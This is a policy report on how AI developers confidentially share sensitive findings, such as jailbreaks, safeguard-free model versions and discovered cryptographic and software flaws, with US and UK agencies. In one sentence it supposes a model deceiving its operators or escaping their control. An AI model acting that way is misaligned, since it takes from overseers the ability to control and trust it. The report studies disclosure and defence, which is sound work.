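# How AI developers share sensitive findings confidentially with governments

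## What AI developers share with governments in confidence, and why

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, test those systems before and after release. Some of their findings are sensitive, meaning that publishing them could help someone cause serious harm or would expose trade secrets. Developers share many of these findings privately with governments, and the United States and the United Kingdom have each set up a technical body to receive them. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The UK body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Much of this sharing is voluntary, though some US states and the European Union also require developers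 to report certain events.

One case became public in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, working separately on unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The companies told the US government, consulted officials on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) identified the recipients as CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and signals intelligence. It also reported that Google had told them of progress, that the findings stayed secret for months, and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

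The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued the public warning on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agencies credited disclosures by AI companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat. The agencies told readers that the weaknesses exist and that they should move to newer encryption, but did not explain how to exploit the weaknesses.

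### What passes between them

Test results are the simplest kind of material. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) include in this category safety evaluations by the developer and by outsiders, along with the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. They also want developers to report evidence of dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons, or deception.

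A developer can also give a government access to the model itself. NIST noted in its May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A released model will usually refuse to help with an attack, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Because a version without safeguards is less likely to refuse, it is also one of the more dangerous things a developer can share.

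Another kind of finding is a way to defeat safeguards, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Other developers may need to know about a jailbreak because it can also work on their models.

Software flaws that a model has found raise a different problem because they are usually in somebody else's product. The AI developer cannot fix them, and the people at risk are that product's users. The cryptographic weaknesses are an extreme case because they are in the underlying mathematics, so the encryption itself has to be replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own replacement work, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

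Incident reports describe something that has gone wrong or nearly did. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of large AI developers, distinguishes them from voluntary sharing. An incident report follows a specific event, normally goes only from company to authority, and is often required by law. Voluntary sharing needs no such event and goes in both directions. A developer may therefore have a legal deadline to report a fact in one setting but be free to decide whether to share the same fact in another.

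Research methods are the most sensitive material. They include training techniques, data, model architecture and reward functions (the scoring rules that steer a model's training). Kolt and colleagues propose sharing these details only with governments, while test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to other participating developers and independent experts. They concede that the two categories of information overlap. A technique for making a model behave as its developer intends is both a safety measure and know-how that a competitor could use. The method behind a hazardous ability is even harder to classify. Officials may want it to judge how soon others will reach the same ability, but a leak would help others reach it sooner.

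### Why the sharing is confidential

One reason developers share findings in confidence is that publication could help attackers. In the cryptography case, according to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. Declining to publish would not have been enough to prevent such theft. Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

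This kind of secrecy probably won't last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which is fair evidence that a third could. The companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. On that view, confidentiality is useful because it gives defenders time, but it does little good if they don't use it.

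The other reason for confidentiality is commercial. Rivals could learn what is coming from an unreleased model's test scores, and a training method could save them months of research. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments, companies agreed to treat unreleased model weights, a model's learned numbers, as core intellectual property. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms tell one another, and proposed the new institute as a trusted go-between.

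Developers may also fear that governments will use what they share against them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies stop volunteering information once they expect it to lead to penalties or lawsuits. The forum represents firms that would pay those penalties, so it has an interest in the argument. Still, wherever sharing is voluntary, developers with this fear have a real incentive to withhold information.

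### Why developers tell a government at all

Governments have knowledge about threats that developers lack. The UK government said in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the work requires access to very sensitive knowledge. A developer may see its model give a fluent answer about a pathogen or an attack technique without knowing whether the answer would work or whether any hostile group is looking for it. CAISI brings in such knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from several US agencies take part in national security tests of AI models.

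It is debatable how far this expertise extends beyond the intelligence agencies. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which makes it hard to accept without qualification VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the leading models. The claim is more plausible for code-breaking, where the NSA has long kept some of its best tools highly classified.

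A government can also warn and protect people whom the developer cannot reach. The Federation of American Scientists, in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, stresses that defenders need time to coordinate and build countermeasures once someone finds a dangerous ability. A developer can restrict access to its own model, but officials can work with other companies to turn the ability to defensive use, or tighten export controls to keep it from foreign adversaries. The government can also address the operators of its own networks with an authority no AI company has. In December 2026 the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, and Matishak and Martin describe accompanying guidance on which older methods to find and remove.

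However, the government may act on the developer as well as on third parties. The request to pause work on cryptography went to the companies that had made the disclosures.

### Four legal terms

Public-records laws let anyone request documents that a government body holds. The body must release them unless they fall under an exemption, a category of records that the law allows or requires the government to withhold. The main public-records laws in this report are the US and UK Freedom of Information Acts (US FOIA and UK FOIA).

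A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An owner who discloses it without restriction can permanently lose legal protection for it.

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. Only people with a security clearance may see it. A company's test result does not ordinarily become classified just because it is alarming, and a company cannot classify its own papers.

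Even with a clearance, people may see classified material only if their work requires it, a rule known as need-to-know. Many companies apply a similar rule to their own secrets. The 2023 commitments, for instance, included limiting access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it.

### From the 2023 commitments to the arrangements of 2026

On 21 July 2023 the White House, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments. The companies undertook to do the following:

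- test their models with internal and external red teams;
- work toward sharing information with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what uses suit them;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
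- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitment on information sharing covered safety risks, dangerous or unexpected abilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies would set up or join a forum and engage with governments "as appropriate", but the text named no agency that had to receive findings and set no rules for keeping them private. Under the commitment on public reporting, companies would publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that this was responsible. Results that could not be published responsibly therefore had no designated recipient.

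Eight more companies signed the voluntary commitments to the White House in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They criticise the commitments for being vaguely worded and having no means of monitoring, which makes it hard to tell from public evidence how far the companies complied.

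The UK and US AI Safety Institutes gave developers a channel for sharing information with government. In the November 2023 paper that set up its institute, the UK government acknowledged that developers lacked clear channels for telling it what they knew. The institute was meant to address this by exchanging information on a voluntary basis. It would not be a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The US institute, part of NIST, grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

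Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work more closely with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, insisted the institute's work would not change.

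The tone changed more sharply in the United States. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and renamed the institute CAISI. It was to be industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. It would focus its evaluations on demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

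Lutnick's statement gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations. Eleven months later, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also provided for testing in classified environments. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, then set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. In August, Tucker (2026) found in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new US process remained confidential. By December, VandeHei was comparing the NSA's role in it to a secret regulatory regime, and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. If that report is right, a developer that shares results on an unreleased model may be giving the government control over its release date.

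### The decisions a developer faces

A developer cannot recall a document once officials have read it, so it has to settle five questions before sending anything. They are easiest to answer in this order:

1. What should it report? A score, a working demonstration and a training method can all concern the same ability, but they would do very different amounts of damage in a leak.
2. To whom? The body best able to assess a finding may have no power to act on it.
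3. Under which agreement or duty? A voluntary agreement leaves room to negotiate terms, while a statute may fix both the deadline and the contents.
4. With what legal protection? An official's promise of confidentiality does not by itself defeat a request under a public-records law.
5. With what control over later use? The recipient may want to pass the finding to another agency or an allied government, or rely on it in a decision about the developer's own model.

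## Deciding which findings to report and in how much detail

A large developer produces far more test results than officials could use, so it has to choose the ones that people outside the company need to know about. Most developers start from their safety frameworks, which are their published policies for managing severe risks. These define levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

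At OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" capability level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that would significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could stand in for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new types. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn staff before a model reaches a critical level.

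It is usually better for a developer to tell a government at an alert threshold than to wait for the critical level. Officials may need months to organise a defence, and waiting leaves them less time. Reporting earlier does cause an occasional false alarm.

Some important findings cross no threshold. Flaws in another firm's software may be worth reporting even if the model that found them is otherwise unremarkable. Several small gains in ability can also add up to a serious one, even when no single test result is alarming.

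Developers can borrow from software security, where teams have long sorted urgent flaws from minor ones. CISA ranks vulnerabilities by factors such as how much they could harm the public and how easily an attacker could automate their use. Each rank leads to an action, from monitoring to responding immediately. A developer should also check whether attackers already know about an ability it has found and can get a model that has it. If so, secrecy protects very little, and the developer should focus on warning people quickly.

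When criteria are vague, a company that fears punishment for withholding findings will report too much, making the important reports hard to find, while a company unsure of its legal protection will report too little. Even the word "high" can mean ten expected deaths to one reader and a thousand to another.

### Coordinated disclosure

In June 2024, a group of AI policy researchers who had interviewed 66 experts published a plan for handling such reports, which they called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability can be used for both harm and good. For example, a model's ability to find software flaws can help both attackers and the people who patch them.

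The researchers took the idea from the way security experts disclose software vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maker of the product in private, gives it time to prepare a fix, and publishes afterwards. A coordinating body can help when the finder does not know whom to tell or when many companies need the warning. The 2024 plan adapts this to AI in four steps:

1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
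2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government. An outside finder also tells the developer.
3. The coordinator checks what kind of risk the report concerns and how urgent it is, then forwards it to the agency that leads on that risk.
4. Defenders verify the finding and respond. They include government agencies, AI companies and others who can reduce the harm, such as firms that make DNA to order.

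The researchers illustrate the plan with an imaginary company that is partway through training a model when it discovers that the model can break into critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find and patch weaknesses across several industries. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

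A software company can largely end the danger from a flaw by patching it, but an AI developer cannot stop others from training a model with the same dangerous ability as its own.

### The four gaps, then and now

The researchers identified four gaps that hindered their plan. The first was in evaluation, where tests were unreliable and hard to compare between companies, and experts did not agree on which abilities were dangerous. CAISI's record suggests that governments have since become much better at testing. There has been less progress towards agreement on thresholds, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still set different ones.

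Some findings also went unreported because finders had good reasons to keep quiet. Companies worried that agencies with weak security would leak their secrets, and no office was clearly responsible for receiving voluntary reports. Some finders risked breaking the law. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it could face criminal penalties, and proving that a model can design an illegal drug might involve making the drug. A developer in that position should get legal advice before trying to confirm the result.

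CAISI's agreements with developers have eased the practical side of this problem, but the federal legal duty to report has weakened. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to give the Commerce Department certain test results, and the researchers wanted Congress to give that duty a firmer legal basis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting duties now come mainly from states and the European Union.

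The coordination gap was the lack of a central office to collect reports and send them on. The researchers thought 15 staff and about $8 million a year would be enough for 100 to 1,000 reports. CAISI now does part of this job as industry's main contact, although the commerce secretary gave it that role in a statement, not through the legislation the researchers wanted. The closest match to their design is Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse launched in July 2026, but it handles only software vulnerabilities found with AI. Developers also still report directly to agencies, as when they told both CAISI and the NSA about the weaknesses in cryptography. The researchers had allowed for this alongside a central office.

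Finally, there was a defence gap, meaning that no agency was clearly in charge of some risks. The plan called for a standing working group on each major risk, with a lead agency. The TRAINS Taskforce has the narrower job of bringing agencies together to test models. The joint warning about cryptography in December 2026 is good evidence that agencies can act together on a cyber finding, but it is much less clear who would lead if a developer reported that a model was deceiving its operators or escaping their control.

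### Sorting information by recipient

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information routinely, whereas coordinated disclosure starts from a single alarming discovery. They sort the information by who should receive it.

| Category | What it includes | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Architecture, computing power, data, reward functions and training techniques, including those for planned models; how people use existing models | Governments only |
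| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Alignment methods, safeguards against misuse, security standards, screening of staff and customers | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |

Developers would receive information only if they also contribute it. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity, and they want it to give companies a reason to join and to stop others from benefiting without contributing. However, a company outside the scheme may get no warning about a reported weakness that its own model shares.

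Government recipients should also be able to protect the material, understand it, act on it and stay impartial. Few agencies are strong in all four respects, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialist cyber and biosecurity agencies might receive the reports in their own fields.

The two 2024 plans differ on whether developers should report training methods. Kolt and colleagues would share them with governments, which they think need a deep understanding of the technology to judge its risks. The coordinated disclosure plan would leave architecture, datasets and training techniques out of reports, because these are commercially valuable and an obvious target for theft. Leaving them out is the safer default, since an agency cannot leak information it never received. It works less well when officials must estimate how soon another country could copy an ability, because the answer may depend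 on the training method.

Only parts of Kolt and colleagues' scheme exist today. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) found that Amazon describes exchanging threat patterns and countermeasures with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This comes fairly close to reciprocity because the forum is a membership body. Outside experts also have some role. Anthropic commits to showing external reviewers a nearly complete version of its periodic risk reports when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board.

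### What companies promise to tell governments

Most of the promises in company frameworks to notify a government are weak, and some have become weaker.

Anthropic used to have one of the clearest commitments to notify a government. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier version of its policy, under which the company would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed protections beyond ASL-2, the second step on its scale of safeguards. The July 2026 version lists eight governance commitments, none of which is to notify a government. For models that could help develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic makes a narrower promise to identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen, recommend ways to detect and respond to them, and "share this content with policymakers". The policy doesn't specify which agency would receive this content or when. The company says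 it deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so it may have reporting duties that the policy does not mention.

Google DeepMind (2025) said that if a model reached a critical level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help the development of safe AI. Because the risk must be "unmitigated", the clause does not apply if the company believes its safeguards have dealt with the danger, even though officials might want to know that the model has reached that level. The passage on assessing risk in the April 2026 version is looser still, stating that Google DeepMind "may engage relevant external actors, including governments" to inform its practices. A commentary on that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises its reliance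 on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that the company's risk assessments draw on feedback from the US government and the European Commission "where appropriate". OpenAI made a firmer commitment for one model, Astra, saying in its plans for the model's critical cyber capabilities that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test them.

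Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including how firmly each company commits to sharing information with governments and industry peers.

| Score for information sharing | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 75% | Amazon |
| 50% | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| 25% | Cohere, Meta, xAI |
| 10% | Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| 0% | Magic |

G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, earned its high score partly by promising detailed information to its own government. Other companies lost marks for saying that they "may" share something or for not specifying what they would share. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but by August it had weakened this to "we may notify".

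These scores are poor predictors of what developers will tell governments, because they measure only written promises and combine sharing with governments and sharing with competitors. OpenAI scored 10% but still told the US government about the weaknesses it had found in cryptography. Anthropic's 90% is based on the notification clause from its earlier policy. A government that wants dependable notice would do better to rely on a signed agreement or a law.

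### How much detail to send

Once a developer has decided to report, it can choose among roughly three levels of detail.

The least revealing option is a bare warning that an ability or weakness exists, with some idea of how serious it is. The recipient can raise the alarm and start on any defence that is already available. The public warning about cryptography was of this kind, and operators could act on it because newer encryption already existed. A bare warning is much less useful when nobody knows the remedy. It is also hard to verify, so officials may reasonably wonder whether a company is exaggerating what its model can do. Even a bare warning carries some risk, because a rival who learns that something is possible knows where to look.

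A developer can go further and send its results with an explanation of how it got them. The coordinated disclosure plan calls for roughly this level of detail: which model the report concerns, how sensitive the information is, every relevant test and its result, the safeguards in place, and the computing power used in training. Officials can then judge whether the evidence is sound and compare the model with others. A leak would embarrass the company and help its competitors. It might also show attackers which safeguards are weak, but it would not give them a working attack.

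The most revealing option is to share reproducible material, meaning anything that would let the recipient recreate the result, such as working attack code, access to the model without its safeguards, or a full training recipe. Government experts can then confirm the finding and build defences against it. But the agency then holds dangerous material that could be stolen and used.

It makes sense for a developer to send only the detail the recipient needs to make its next decision, and to add more if officials explain why they need it. An agency may set aside a report that has too little detail to assess. The developer can reduce that risk by saying what it has left out and offering to discuss it.

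### A worked case

A developer might discover that its unreleased model is far better at finding software flaws than any model on the market. It could then share three documents: the model's test scores, a description of unpatched flaws the model has found in other firms' software, and an explanation of the training method that produced the ability. Each document may suit a different agency, and a legal deadline may apply to some of the contents.

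Document A should include the methods along with the results. Officials can learn little from a score unless they know what tools the model had, how many attempts it got, how much computing power it could use, and whether its safeguards were switched on. They will also want earlier models' scores on the same tests, to see whether the new model is a small improvement or a large jump. The developer can leave out how it trained the model and, at least at first, the test questions and solutions. If officials doubt the results, the developer can let them run their own tests.

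Document B needs the most detail, but not every reader needs all of it. The maker of each product needs enough to reproduce the flaw, or it may be unable to fix it. An agency that checks the flaws needs similar detail. Officials deciding which flaws to fix first need only the names of the products, the likely damage and any sign that attackers already know about the flaws. The developer should split the document so that each software maker sees only the flaws in its own products, because the complete list would be far more useful to a thief than any single entry. Most of the danger passes once users have installed the patches, so the document may need strict protection for only a limited time.

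The developer should at first share only a warning based on Document C. It can tell officials that the ability came from a training method, not simply from a larger model, and estimate how much money, data and expertise a competitor would need to copy it. That is often enough for officials to judge how long defenders have to prepare. The developer should withhold the method itself unless officials can name a decision that depends on it and show that they can keep it safe. No patch will make this document harmless, and it may stay valuable as a trade secret for years.

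The developer should keep the three documents in separate files, each with its own list of approved readers. An official who needs only the scores then does not have to receive the document describing the flaws, and a leak of either document would not reveal the training method.

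## Choosing the recipient inside the US government

A developer that wants to share a finding voluntarily can choose among about ten parts of the US government. They differ in what their staff understand, whether they can handle classified material, and what they could do to the developer afterwards. Responsibilities moved several times during 2026, and the table shows them as of early December.

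| Body | Purpose | Main expertise | Classified material | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Tests commercial models; industry's main contact | Evaluating AI models | Its agreements allow classified testing, but it leads only unclassified evaluations | None of its own |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | Runs export controls | Trade in sensitive technology | Yes | Can restrict who receives a model |
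| TRAINS Taskforce | Brings agencies together to test models | That of its members | Depends on the member | None |
| NSA (Defense Department) | Signals intelligence and protection of classified networks | Cyber operations and code-breaking | Yes, routinely | Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models |
| CISA (Department of Homeland Security) | Protects civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure | Software flaws | Yes, though it mostly issues public warnings | None, but it can order civilian agencies to secure their systems |
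| Office of the National Cyber Director, ONCD (White House) | Coordinates cybersecurity policy | Policy, not testing | Yes | None directly; it advises the president |
| Treasury Department | Financial policy; set up Gold Eagle | The financial system | Yes | Financial sanctions, which seldom concern a US developer |
| Energy Department, including its National Nuclear Security Administration | Maintains nuclear weapons; owns the national laboratories | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes, routinely | Controls information about nuclear weapons |
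| National Institutes of Health and other health agencies | Medical research and public health | Biology and disease | Not part of most of their work | Mainly conditions on research funding |
| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | Coordinates federal policy on AI | Its members are senior officials, not testers | Its leader can; its own rules are not public | None announced, but some members run agencies with strong powers |

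### CAISI and the Commerce Department

CAISI, now called CAISSI, is the usual place to start. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and the center changed its name to match. Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are much the same as before and still include serving as industry's "primary point of contact".

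The centre is small for that job. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. This turnover matters to a developer because a confidential channel depends partly on knowing the people who receive the findings.

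Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Political staff could also see test results that developers meant for technical experts.

In June 2026 the administration told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A developer with confidential findings may welcome the pause, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence of how good the centre's tests are or whether it treats companies evenly. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a user.

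CAISI cannot block a release, but its parent department, Commerce, can restrict one through export controls, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. In June 2026 the department used these controls against two Anthropic models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as peripheral to that decision, even though CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had more influence. A good relationship with CAISI therefore gives a developer only limited protection against restrictions by the Commerce Department.

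### The cyber agencies

The NSA probably has the deepest cyber expertise in the government, but it also has the most mixed motives. Its director holds several posts, including commander of US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in cyberspace. One person therefore oversees both the defence of American networks and attacks on foreign ones. Joshua Rudd discussed the roles of director and commander in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), when he was the nominee.

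The agency also wants AI models for its own use. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted "access to all the models". It was already trying out versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials said the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A developer that reports a new hacking ability to the NSA should assume that some readers of the report would like to use the ability.

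Defense One points out that NSA "access" to a model could mean using it through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or testing it against classified networks. The first option is the safest if officials only need to check a result, because the model's weights stay with the developer.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has commercial power as a large customer. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models.

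CISA is a more natural recipient for flaws in ordinary software. It works with the companies that run power systems, water systems and hospitals, and it can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA helped issue the cryptography warning in December 2026, so it can still reach a wide audience, but it's less certain that it could quickly check a long list of difficult flaws.

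ONCD is useful when agencies disagree or nobody is taking charge. It coordinates policy and has no laboratory for testing findings, so a developer would normally give it a summary. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to set up the vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, and made it jointly responsible with the NSA and CISA for designing the classified cyber tests. Treasury officials understand what an attack could do to banks, but they would need technical help to judge most findings about AI.

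### Nuclear and biological specialists

For many kinds of finding, a developer reaches the specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, with CAISI's predecessor in the chair. The name stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. Its founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's AI office;
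- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

By May 2026 experts from more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. Together they develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming on subjects ranging from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to cybersecurity and conventional military power. The taskforce is a way of sharing expertise, and a developer would normally approach it through CAISI.

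Under US law, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be classified from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. A developer whose model gives a worrying answer about a nuclear bomb should therefore not email the answer to CAISI. It can instead tell CAISI or the Energy Department that it has a possible nuclear finding, without describing it, and ask how to hand it over. The Energy Department has experts who can judge whether the answer is right, both in its laboratories and in the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons.

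The route for biological findings is less clear. NIH has expertise in disease and laboratory work, but it is mainly a research organisation and does not track hostile groups. No health agency has a role in AI comparable to the NSA's in cyber. This is a serious gap because generalists struggle to interpret biological results. An official needs laboratory experience to know which missing step would stop a beginner. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share certain details only with the government, covering the biological data used in training and tests of a model's ability to design experiments and pass on practical laboratory knowledge. For now, the practical choice is to go to CAISI and ask which biologists will see the report.

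### The October task force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

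The White House AI task force is meant to coordinate policy and talk to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that this puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. CISA had no visible part in the task force at its launch (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*), which is odd for a group meant to work with critical infrastructure.

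Nothing announced so far makes the task force a recipient of technical findings, and a developer has good reason not to treat it as one. Its members can get agencies to act, but they are senior officials who would have to pass any evidence to someone else to check. The FTC can also sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A developer might reasonably give the task force a short briefing on a problem that needs a decision from the president, but it should send the supporting documents to a technical agency.

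### Who has the final word on cyber capability

CAISI became industry's main contact in June 2025, a year before the president gave the NSA its role in judging commercial models. By May 2026 officials openly disagreed about the roles of CAISI and the NSA. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, reported a sharp split over whether intelligence agencies should have a bigger role in evaluating models. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who wanted little regulation. Announcements about CAISI's testing disappeared from NIST's website during the fight.

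Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), largely settled the cyber question in the NSA's favour. It requires the agencies that design the classified tests to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The NSA director decides what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The Commerce Department is not among those the NSA director must consult, and the order does not mention CAISI.

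CAISI leads unclassified evaluations across several kinds of risk, while the NSA makes one classified judgement about hacking ability. CAISI is therefore a developer's official contact but cannot settle the question the developer may care about most. It could test a model and find it only slightly better than its rivals, and the NSA could then conclude the opposite from tests that the company may never see. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that a company can refuse to join the programme but "can't decline the label".

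In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's cyber expertise but argued that CAISI had earned the trust of leading AI companies and should be able to publish its research. The two agencies already meet in the TRAINS Taskforce, but a report to one may not reach the right person in the other. A developer with an important cyber finding should therefore tell both, as the companies did with the weaknesses in cryptography. A developer with a chemical or biological finding usually doesn't need to involve the NSA at the start.

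### How findings travel between agencies

Need-to-know becomes complicated when several agencies test one model. A developer can ask officials to apply the rule to its confidential documents too.

In a test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a specialist from an Energy Department laboratory needs to see the nuclear questions, the model's answers and whether its safeguards were on, but not its hacking scores or release date. CAISI's project leader needs the overall result but may not need to know exactly why an answer would work, which could be classified. The developer may learn even less, perhaps only that the model gave useful help, and then have to fix the problem without the details.

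Kolt and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which a developer may disclose a dangerous ability to some agencies and not others. This is easier to arrange before the developer shares any documents, because it has little practical control over copies once several agencies hold them.

NIST has confirmed that evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST also lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluating AI during purchasing. CAISI therefore receives companies' confidential test results and also helps the government choose what to buy. A developer could reasonably ask for a barrier between the two jobs.

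Less is public about sharing with allies. The same NIST list includes joint work by CAISI and UK AISI, so their staff do cooperate, but the list does not show which company documents they share. The NSA has shared intelligence with its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts for decades, but there is no public information on whether it gives them findings from AI developers.

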